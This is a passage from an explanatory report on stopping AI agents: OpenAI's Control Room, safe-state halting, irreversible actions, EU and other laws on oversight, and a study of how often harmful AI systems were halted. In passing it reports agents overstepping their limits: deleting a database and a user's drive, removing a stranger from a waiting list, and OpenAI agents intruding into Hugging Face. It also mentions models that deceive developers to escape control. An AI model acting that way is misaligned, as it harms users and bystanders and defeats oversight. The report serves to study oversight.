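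OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that tracks all the company's research jobs that use a model, including agents in training and testing. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. Monitoring software sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the system checks whether it still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The check uses temporarily stored permissions, so a stop can take up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is working to make it immediate. According to Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, OpenAI introduced the system partly because an earlier alert had not produced the expected stop.

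A reliable 35-second stop is valuable when a job runs for days, but it is almost four times as long as the PocketOS agent needed to delete everything. The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring program triggers the stop. In July OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, and a faster stop would not have shortened that delay. Control Room cuts off the model's output, so a command already sent to an outside service could still take effect. It also covers only research jobs. OpenAI told reporters that its public products run on a more centralised system with its own emergency procedures.

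### Halting in a safe state

Stopping an agent quickly can be a mistake if it is in the middle of a task. A safe state is one in which a halted system does no further harm and leaves no dangerous half-finished work. The European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can be halted in a safe state, but it doesn't define what counts as safe.

Engineers have dealt for decades with processes that are dangerous to stop abruptly. Perez explains that switching off a chemical plant abruptly can release the heat and pressure that the running process keeps under control. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order. If a measurement crosses a danger threshold, a separate safety system closes the right valves automatically. In a common design, losing power also moves the plant towards its safe state, so a broken safety system does not leave it running unprotected.

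Control Room follows the same principle. If it fails or someone tampers with it, research jobs can't get any more output from the model. That is a sensible default for research, where the main harm is lost time, but it would be a poor one for an agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records between two systems, because some records might then be in neither system.

For the workshop, a safe state would mean that the bank had either paid each invoice or had no instruction to pay it, and that the ledger matched the bank's records. The agent would also be locked out of the bank until someone restored its access. To reach that state, the agent might have to finish recording a payment that had already gone out, even after the bookkeeper pressed stop. A good stop therefore blocks new payments immediately but allows a short list of cleanup steps.

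Designers can sometimes suspend only the steps that depend on an action awaiting approval, rather than halt the whole agent. If the agent is holding the €8,400 payment because of the new account number, it should also hold the email telling the timber supplier that the money is on its way, but it can still pay the electricity bill. Since less work stops while an action is held, people have less reason to approve it just to get things moving again.

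However, the harness then needs an accurate map of which steps depend on which, and some links are easy to miss. All ten payments draw on the same bank balance, so releasing the €8,400 later might leave too little for wages. A fraudster who got one false invoice into the mailbox may also have sent another. Suspending part of the work makes sense when the doubt concerns a single payment, but everything should stop if the doubt concerns the agent itself or the information it relies on.

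### Restoring, refunding and what cannot be undone

Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved copy. It works only if someone made the copy before the mistake, stored it where the agent could not delete it, and checked that it could be restored. In another incident from Wang and colleagues' study, Google's Antigravity agent was meant to clear one project's temporary files but deleted an entire section of the user's drive. The command it used bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

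Restoring a good copy can cause problems too. If the workshop restores last night's ledger, it loses this morning's correct entries along with the wrong ones. The restored ledger would also list invoices as unpaid that the bank has since paid, so the agent might pay them again. Rolling back one system is safe only if the other systems it works with still match its restored state.

When there is nothing to restore, people can try a compensating action, which is a new action meant to offset the old one. A shop can refund a customer, and the workshop can cancel an order or send a correction. These actions usually need someone else's cooperation and rarely put everything back as it was. For example, a supplier may charge for cancelling an order of timber it has already cut.

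Sometimes no compensating action is available. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list to see whether it could. When asked to reverse this, it reported that it could not restore the person's place. That member had never used the agent and had no way to control it.

The same action can be reversible or irreversible, depending on the circumstances. An agent's change to a file is easy to reverse if the system keeps old versions, and may be permanent if it doesn't. A transfer between a business's own accounts takes seconds to reverse, but a transfer to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. An email can be retrieved while the mail server is holding it in a queue, but once the recipient has read it, the sender can only follow up with a correction.

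Zhu and Cai similarly point out that an agent may perform well in a test simulation that resets after each attempt, but nobody can reset the consequences of a short command to a live bank's systems. In the research they reviewed, they found better evidence of agents' growing capabilities than of their ability to recover safely from mistakes.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reversibility depends on what the agent is allowed to do, and that adding an undo button later cannot make its actions reversible. Designers can therefore replace a permanent action with one that leaves time for correction. The agent can save an email as a draft, move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, or schedule a payment for the end of the day. If PocketOS's hosting service had kept deleted databases for a week, the disaster there would have been only an inconvenience. These delays make everything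 slower, and they help only if somebody uses the extra time to check what the agent did.

### Stopping halfway through ten payments

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists accounting software, document stores, email and bank connections among the systems that an invoice-paying agent works across. A stop affects each of these systems differently.

Suppose the workshop's agent has ten invoices to pay, and the fourth is the fraudster's. The bookkeeper notices the unfamiliar account number in the activity log and presses stop.

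| Payment | Situation when she presses stop | What happens without further action | What she can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | The bank has paid the right suppliers | They stay paid | Nothing needs recovering |
| 4, the false €8,400 invoice | The bank has accepted the transfer | The fraudster receives the money | Perhaps some or all of it, if the bank can recall it in time |
| 5 | The request has gone to the bank but no reply has come back | It may or may not go through | Unknown until the bank answers |
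| 6 | The bank has instructions to pay tomorrow morning | It goes out tomorrow | All of it, if she cancels today |
| 7 | A subagent is preparing the payment | The subagent pays it, unless the stop reaches the subagent too | All of it, if she stops the subagent first |
| 8 to 10 | The agent has not started | They do not go out | Nothing has left the account |

Only payments 8 to 10 are certain to stop. The bookkeeper should call the bank about payment 4 first, because the chance of recovering the money falls over time. She can also cut off the agent's access to the bank. That should block payment 7 if the subagent uses the same credentials, but it will not cancel payment 6, because the bank already has that instruction. She has to cancel that payment herself, which requires her own login.

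Payment 5 is the easiest to get wrong. She may pay the supplier twice if she assumes that the payment failed and sends it again, or not at all if she assumes that it succeeded. The usual safeguard is to give every payment a unique reference, so that a bank or payment service that supports this can recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Without that reference, she has to wait for the bank to confirm what happened.

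She needs to check the ledger against the bank's own list for each of the ten invoices. If she only restored the ledger from the morning's copy, payments 1 to 3 would look unpaid.

For that, she needs a record of each payment showing the invoice and order, the exact amount and account number, who or what approved it, and the bank's reply. The record should also include any future payment date and identify which agent or subagent made the request and with which credentials. The harness should write one entry before it sends a request and another when the answer arrives, because payment 5 would be missing from the record if it wrote only the second.

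The record must be kept where the agent cannot edit it. Zhu and Cai argue that people should be able to check whether an agent succeeded, and what important side effects it had, using evidence other than the model's own account. If the agent's final message lists seven payments and the bank statement shows five, the bookkeeper should rely on the bank statement and find out what happened to the other two.

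## What does the law require of those who build and run agents?

Backups that an agent cannot delete, unique payment references and a stop control that works from a phone all cost money, so a provider may leave them out unless the law requires them. The European Union's AI Act goes further than most laws in requiring such safeguards. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules on human oversight do not apply yet and will cover only some agents. Older laws on data protection and financial trading already impose related duties.

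### When an agent counts as high-risk

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are broad enough to cover them, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". The Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways.

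One way a system qualifies as high-risk is by being a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent assessment under certain EU safety laws, such as those on lifts and medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, made clear that a system meant only for convenience or better performance has no safety function. Matthias's self-adjusting lift would therefore probably not count as high-risk unless its failure could endanger people or property.

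The other way is by use. The Act lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Nannini and colleagues applied this list to common types of agent. They class an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but one that checks invoices and triggers payments as high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness.

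So the agent that paid €8,400 to a fraudster would probably fall outside these rules, and the Act would not require its provider to build a stop button. The list is based on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not on how much money an agent can lose or whether anyone can undo its actions.

Suppose the workshop now wants to hire a tenth employee and buys an agent that reads applications, scores them and emails rejections. That agent is high-risk, even in a firm this small. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding a human reviewer does not change this classification, because it depends on what the system is for. Splitting the work among three agents that read, score and email does not change it either, because the Commission would judge linked agents with a joint high-risk purpose as one system.

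Systems that pose no significant risk are exempt, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. An agent that only sorts applications by date might qualify. A system that profiles people never qualifies, and scoring applicants normally involves profiling.

The draft guidelines could bring many more general-purpose agents into the high-risk category. If a provider markets an agent as suitable for almost any office task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the agent ranking job candidates. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

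A deployer can also become a provider by changing an agent's intended purpose. If the workshop used its invoice agent to rank applicants, it could take on the provider's design duties, which a nine-person furniture firm could hardly meet. People who use an agent for purely personal purposes are not deployers under the Act, so they don't have to appoint an overseer for their own shopping agent.

### What Article 14 asks of the design

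The current text of the oversight rule, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

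Article 14 then lists what the system must enable its overseers to do. The right-hand column below applies each point to the workshop's hiring agent, with the bookkeeper as overseer.

| Paragraph | What the overseer must be able to do | The hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that it misreads scanned documents, and can see that it has rejected every applicant who sent one |
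| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | The screen reminds her that a low score may be wrong |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "72" is a rank, a percentage or a prediction |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She invites someone the agent rejected |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She stops it, and can see who has received an answer and who is still waiting |

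The provider has to supply these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves it considerable discretion. The point on automation bias is especially modest, because it requires only that overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely on a machine, not that they overcome it. A provider might argue that a warning on the screen is enough. The general duty in the first paragraph is more demanding, because oversight that regularly misses errors is hard to describe as effective.

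The power to "reverse" an output is also limited. The bookkeeper can change "rejected" back to "invited" in the agent's records, but by then the best candidate may have accepted another job. Article 14 does not expressly require the agent to hold its emails until the end of the day. A regulator could still infer that requirement from the general duty, since an overseer who sees decisions only after they take effect cannot prevent much.

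The text calls for a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Perez points out that the text does not specify who may press the button or when, how to deal with a system that resists, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

Article 14 also does not generally require a human in the loop. The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Even this rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it is deemed disproportionate under the law. For other high-risk systems, it can be enough for a person to monitor the agent by exception as it acts, provided the oversight is effective. Anthropic's argument that regulators should not require approval of every action is therefore not an objection to Article 14.

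### What the deployer must do

Even if the provider builds a good stop button, someone at the workshop has to know when to use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the workshop, as the deployer, must follow the agent's instructions for use, assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them support.

A small firm can fall short on any of these requirements. The bookkeeper may know invoices well but nothing about judging a joiner's application, so she could lack the competence to oversee the hiring agent. If the owner complains whenever she overrides it, she lacks the authority. If she has to check 200 applications between two payroll runs, she lacks the support. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked to document this duty often point to an organisational chart and assume that is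 enough. A chart shows who has the job, but not whether that person has the skill or time to do it.

Article 26 also imposes a duty to stop, which Article 14 does not. If the workshop has reason to think the agent may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the agent and promptly tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products. After a serious incident, such as a serious breach of fundamental rights, the workshop must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

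The workshop must keep the automatic logs it controls from the agent for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. Before using such a system on its own workers, an employer must inform them and their representatives.

The deployer may organise its staff as it likes, but the oversight measures it carries out are the ones the provider has identified. If the provider has not foreseen that the agent might email the same rejection to everyone, the workshop may have neither an instruction to watch for it nor a control to prevent it. The provider also cannot tell whether the person watching the agent has any training. A provider or deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

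In July the EU relaxed a broader training duty. Every provider and deployer must now take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stricter rule that high-risk systems must have competent overseers still applies.

### When the duties begin

Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them.

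| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply |

The delay is 16 months for the listed uses and a year for products. The European Parliament and Council attribute it to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up enforcement authorities. For industrial machinery, the Commission must instead write comparable requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

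High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, except for those meant for public authorities. The exemption covers further copies of the same type and model, so a provider that sells one hiring agent in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without meeting Article 14. Providers often add tools to their agents or replace the underlying language model, and some of these changes may be significant enough to end the exemption.

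### Standards and guidance still to come

Article 14 is short because the EU expected technical standards to supply the detail. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. These standards are voluntary, but a provider who doesn't follow them has to prove compliance another way.

The Commission announced the first such standard for the AI Act on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers quality management, or how a company organises its work, but not oversight. The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes it as terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector, intended mainly for organisations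 that put AI systems on the market. DIN published the draft on 7 August and took public comments until 7 October. In January, the working drafts that Nannini and colleagues studied still covered oversight in the same document as logging and transparency.

Companies have a large say in this process because their experts do much of the work of drafting standards. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this could dilute the constraints on agents. On 27 November the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

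Official guidance is also incomplete. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) predicts that the Commission will adopt the final guidelines on classification by the end of 2026. These will settle only which systems are high-risk. Guidelines on the duties are to follow, and the July amendment added Article 26 to the subjects the Commission must cover. A provider designing a hiring agent today therefore has the text of Article 14 and a draft standard, but no official explanation of what a safe state is.

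Agents are slowly starting to appear in EU law and policy discussions. The July amendment lists "Agentic AI" among the emerging technologies for which inspection bodies can seek approval, but it creates no special duties. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed agents in November as a possible subject for future advice.

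### Decisions that need a human

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan counts, and rejecting a job application generally does too. The rule protects individuals, so it does not cover paying a timber company's invoice.

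A company can make such decisions automatically if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the article so that companies could use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

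Europe's data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on each result. The human involvement must be meaningful, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed its decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's part had been little more than symbolic.

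In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, which said that its customers made the actual decisions. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrets.

The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would escape Article 22 as it did not grant loans, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody has objected.

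The same reasoning could apply to hiring agents. If the workshop's owner interviews only the five applicants with the highest scores and never opens the other files, the agent has effectively rejected everyone else, however carefully she chooses among the five. She would have a better claim to be making the decisions herself if she read a reasonable number of low-scoring applications and sometimes interviewed one of those applicants.

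Articles 14 and 22 therefore protect different people. Article 14 gives an overseer the means to intervene, though she might never use them. Under Article 22, the applicant has a right to have a human involved but not the power to stop the agent. Using an agent may breach Article 22 if nobody considers the individual cases, even if anyone can halt it instantly.

### Korea, Vietnam, China and Singapore

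South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it singles out sensitive uses, including hiring, loans, healthcare and energy, which it calls high-impact AI. Companies that offer such systems must arrange for people to manage and supervise them, plan for risks, protect users and keep records. The wording on supervision is more general than the EU's Article 14 and does not list stopping the system among an overseer's powers. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Perez notes that a separate Korean law on digital services mentions an "emergency shutdown".

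Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them and intervene, and deployers to preserve that ability in use. The EU divides these duties in the same way. Vietnam gives systems already in use 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, whereas the EU exempts most older systems until their design changes.

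China has no single AI law and instead sets duties through rules for particular services. Its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people refuse decisions that are made only by automated means and have a major effect on their interests, much like Article 22 of the EU's GDPR. Since 2022, companies that recommend content by algorithm have had to let users switch off personal recommendations, with immediate effect. Under rules from 2023, a provider of generative AI that discovers illegal content must stop producing it and correct the model. The off switch for recommendations is unusual because ordinary users control it, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act provides a stop button only for the person overseeing the system.

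Singapore's framework, which its regulator IMDA published in January 2026, is the only one of these written specifically for agents. It is also the most concrete; for example, it advises companies to check over time whether their overseers still review requests properly. A workshop in Singapore would find more practical help there than the European workshop can find in Article 14, but following the framework is voluntary.

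Perez examined forty laws, standards and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping AI systems. None fully set out how to coordinate an interruption, what evidence to preserve or when a system may restart. He adds that US state laws on AI require companies to report, assess and disclose, but that Congress has passed no general rules on stopping AI systems.

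### The trading kill switch

Financial regulators have already written rules for software that acts too quickly for a person to approve each step. An EU regulation on algorithmic trading, which has applied since January 2018, requires investment firms to have a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, at any or all of the exchanges and other trading venues they are connected to.

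The regulation deals with several questions that Article 14 leaves open. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is behind every order. Its compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill functionality or be in constant contact with someone who does. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk-control function must monitor trading in real time, and the monitoring system must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event.

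The regulation also requires automatic controls, so firms don't rely only on people reacting. Firms must set limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and their systems must check each order against these limits before sending it. They must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches that limit, the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. Perez found that laws on AI largely omit this restart stage.

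The kill functionality cancels only orders that nobody has yet accepted, so completed trades stand. Trading firms have an advantage over most companies that use agents, because an order is a standard message that every exchange can cancel. A hiring agent may work through email, a calendar and several job sites, which have no common command for withdrawing everything the agent has done.

Even so, parts of the trading rules would be easy to apply to AI agents. A provider could label every request with the agent that made it, or switch an agent off automatically after 50 rejections in an hour. Neither step requires agreement among email companies and job sites.

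### Do these duties fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act fits agents badly. They say it rests on tacit assumptions that people can draw a clear boundary around a system when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company has a distinct role. These assumptions may not hold for an agent. The workshop might connect its hiring agent to a new job site in March, and in April the supplier of the underlying model might change how the model reads applications. The agent's provider may not have assessed the agent with either change. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's approach to oversight unsuited to systems meant to work largely without people.

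Nannini and colleagues are more willing to work within the Act's existing text. They note that the EU regulated AI systems in general so that it would not need a new definition for each new design, and that the Act expressly covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy". But they conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts during use and nobody can trace how. On this reading, the Act does apply to such agents, and providers will not be able to sell them lawfully for high-risk uses once its duties take effect.

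Article 14 may still be workable when an agent acts too fast for an overseer to stop it, as the PocketOS agent did. It requires measures that match a system's autonomy, and a regulator could reasonably read this as requiring narrow permissions or automatic limits where people are too slow. The trading rules state such requirements clearly, but it is unclear whether a general law could do so for every kind of agent.

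Article 14 is harder to apply when several companies share the work. It places the duty of design on the system's provider, which may control only part of what has to stop. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it. This duty would also cover cloud companies and model suppliers. It would close the gap, but more companies could then interrupt a customer's work by mistake.

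The limited scope of the high-risk list may matter more than any of this. The list doesn't seem to cover the PocketOS agent, which was doing routine software work, or the workshop's invoice agent, which pays companies, so better wording in Article 14 would probably not have helped either firm. Extending the list to every agent that can spend money or delete files would cover much ordinary office software, including agents that make payments as small as €12 for screws. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. At PocketOS, such an inventory could have exposed the token's excessive permissions.

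## Who can order a stop from outside, and how often are harmful systems stopped?

Suppose the workshop's agent started emailing false payment demands to other firms. The bookkeeper could stop it, but the firms receiving the emails could not. If she was on holiday or refused to act, someone outside would need the power to order the workshop, or one of the companies behind the agent, to halt it. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that building an off switch does not settle who should have that power or when they may use it.

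For any stop, he asks what people can technically halt, who has authority to halt it, what evidence justifies halting it, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. The table summarises his answers for three older technologies and for AI agents.

| | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people can halt | The steps, at once | The process, in a set order | A train, in coordination with the others | Parts of the system, each separately |
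| Who has authority | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers check it and act | Developer, deployer and infrastructure company, each for its own part |
| What evidence justifies it | A visible danger | A reading beyond a threshold set in advance | Signals defined in the rule book | Mostly the company's own judgement |
| Whose knowledge counts | Anyone's | Certified experts and officials | Passengers' and staff's | Divided among developer, deployer and user |

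A stop can fail even when the mechanism works. If a passenger on a British train pulls the alarm between stations, the train keeps going and the driver decides where to halt, because people can leave more safely at a platform. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm and it worked, but nobody told them so. They saw little or no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

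People also need to know that they are allowed to intervene. The escalator near Boston already had an emergency button when the fatal accident happened in February 2026. Afterwards, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, though one rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked.

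Perez lists six places where someone could intervene in an AI agent's operation: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors inside them and the power supply. Different companies usually control them. He found no law in force that provides for halting an agent at several of these places at once, and none that covers the servers, the processors or the power supply.

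### What public authorities can order

Perez reviewed forty laws, standards and company policies and found seven laws with binding stopping requirements. Only three of the seven apply to an AI system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, an older Korean law on digital services and Vietnam's AI law. The others mostly let an authority or a company suspend a service or a customer's use of it. The forty include thirteen similar American state laws on companion chatbots, so the total would be 28 if those counted as one.

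Public authorities in the EU have to use product safety rules to stop an AI system, because they can't press the stop button that the AI Act requires providers to build. If a national market surveillance authority finds that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can act itself. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that customers are already using, so the authority can order the company to disable a running agent. It can also demand changes to a high-risk system that follows all the rules but is still dangerous.

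The European Commission has a similar power over general-purpose models, such as the one the workshop's agent runs on. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. These powers suit a product with a lasting defect, but an agent can delete a database in nine seconds, long before a regulator opens a case.

South Korea's older law allows more urgent action than its newer AI Basic Act, under which the science minister can order a company to end a violation only after an investigation. Under the older law, the head of any central government agency can order a company to carry out an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could order the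 shutdown of a system that doesn't have one. The older law also doesn't say which agency should take the lead.

Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete of the national laws he reviewed. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension or recall. During the transition period, the authorities can halt any system that was already running when the law took effect if they judge that it poses a risk of serious harm, even without an incident.

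Most other laws depend on the company to notice the danger and report it. California requires developers of the most powerful models to report when a model deceives them to escape their control in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, and New York will require the same from January 2027. Neither state gives the office that receives the report the power to stop the model.

Aviation regulators have a much fuller set of powers. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the model on 13 March 2019, before investigators had established the cause. The order took effect immediately but let planes already in the air finish their journeys. The agency lifted the ban in November 2020, once it had specified the corrections each plane needed before it could fly again, a restart stage that AI laws largely omit.

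A government's power to stop an activity can also do damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order for treating every rig as being as dangerous as the one that had failed, but the government replaced it with another to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An order against a widely used AI model could similarly halt thousands of harmless agents because of a fault in one.

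### The AI Kill Switch Act

No American law on AI lets a public authority halt a running system. A bill in the House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would change that. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

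Under the bill, developers might have to shut a model down, slow its output, restrict who can use it, disable one of its capabilities, or move the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. For example, a company could switch off an agent's ability to make payments and leave the rest running.

The bill allows the secretary to intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario". *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that this means a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. That definition alone could cover a coding agent that deletes one customer's files. But the bill applies only to developers above certain thresholds of revenue and computing power, and its sponsors say the intervention power is for systems that can cause catastrophic harm.

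Perez points out that the secretary could issue an order only after an incident had occurred, not when one was imminent. The graduated measures are meant to apply earlier, when there is evidence of a credible risk, but the company would then act on its own judgement. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours and later go to court, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses relying on a model could lose it without warning.

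Some reports link the bill to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* dates that disclosure to 21 July, but a draft of the bill is dated 13 July, so its sponsors were working on it before the disclosure. They later used the incident to argue for the bill.

Congress has not passed the bill. In early October it was with the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, and Moran was its only cosponsor. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in mid-September that the Senate was about to receive a separate kill switch bill but had no timetable for voting on it or two other AI bills. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

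### How often anything stopped the system

To find out what happens in practice, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his method and had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

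Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or 80 per cent. The table shows what ended the other 241.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud company cutting the system off | 34 | 14% |
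| A technical cutoff built into the system | 32 | 13% |

So the kind of stop people usually mean by a "kill switch" was the least common. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after it began producing racist messages. In 2022, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

The 80 per cent figure depends on a strict definition, under which withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. For example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez recorded no stop. He did record one when Uber suspended its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. The two cases are hard to distinguish, so another researcher might have classified them differently.

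### What was missing

Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the system, and found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In another 506, someone could have switched the system off, but nobody had the legal authority to do so or to insist on it. In the remaining 126, someone would first have had to build the technical means to stop the system.

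One example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial bias, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and suspending it. In 2016, a Tesla drove under a lorry while its Autopilot feature was on, killing the driver. This is an example of missing technology, because no system at the time could have recognised the danger and stopped the car.

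The balance differs for agentic systems, which Perez defines as those that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. The numbers of stops and unused stops in this table are calculated from the rates and totals he reports.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
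| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

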